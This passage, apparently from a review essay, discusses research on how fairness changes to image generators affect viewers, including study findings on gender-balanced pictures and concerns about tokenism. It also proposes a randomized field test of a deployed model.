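*Rethinking digital and AI inclusion* describes one such person's experience. Nidhi, a visually impaired disability advocate of Indian background, helped make an illustrated e-book with an image generator. The descriptions included the words "woman", "Asian" and "blind", and the generator drew an elderly woman although nobody had mentioned age. We can't tell from a single case how common this failure is, but balancing groups wouldn't fix it, because the picture did include a blind Asian woman and still misrepresented Nidhi. The bearded men in AlDahoul's third experiment raise a similar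 problem.

In Sim and colleagues' third study, most women who had seen only objects preferred pictures that match the workforce. Among women who had seen balanced or reversed pictures, the most popular choice was equal numbers of men and women. Men preferred pictures that match the workforce whatever they had seen. Women may therefore come to want balance once they have seen it, although a preference stated a few minutes later is a modest benefit.

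None of these experiments set out to test whether people find such pictures tokenistic. Someone might welcome a Black woman in a set of pictures of chief executives, or suspect that she was included for show because of a rule. Robertson objects that Gemini's diverse senators hide a history of exclusion, which is also partly a claim about what viewers would come to believe. Researchers could test that claim with a method similar to that of AlDahoul's team, by showing people the pictures and asking when women entered the Senate.

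### Following a change to a real product

No published field study appears to compare the users of a deployed image model before and after a fairness change. OpenAI's 2022 evaluation of DALL·E 2 is a partial substitute, and it suggests that users noticed the change in the pictures, but not that anyone's beliefs or decisions changed.

The experiments can't fill this gap, because their participants saw little else about the occupation during the session. Outside the laboratory, people see generated pictures alongside photographs, films and actual colleagues. Suppose one image model produces 5 percent of the pictures of engineers that someone sees, and women appear in 10 percent of that model's pictures and 10 percent of the rest. If the developer raises the model's share of women to 50 percent, the share across all the pictures this person sees rises only to 12 percent. An effect that is small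 after concentrated exposure in the laboratory could easily be undetectable at that level, though a small effect on very many people could still matter.

None of the viewer experiments used pictures from a model tuned with Diffusion-DPO, Fair-GRPO or MultiMaxPO. These methods leave different imbalances within each prompt, so their pictures may affect viewers differently, even if pictures with the same mix of people would have the same effect whatever method produced them.

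A company could test the whole chain by keeping the old version for a random group of consenting users and giving the new one to the rest. It would record which pictures people kept, then survey both groups weeks later about the occupations they had requested pictures of. It would need about 1,600 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as in Sim and colleagues' groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A company with as many users as OpenAI should be able to find enough participants.
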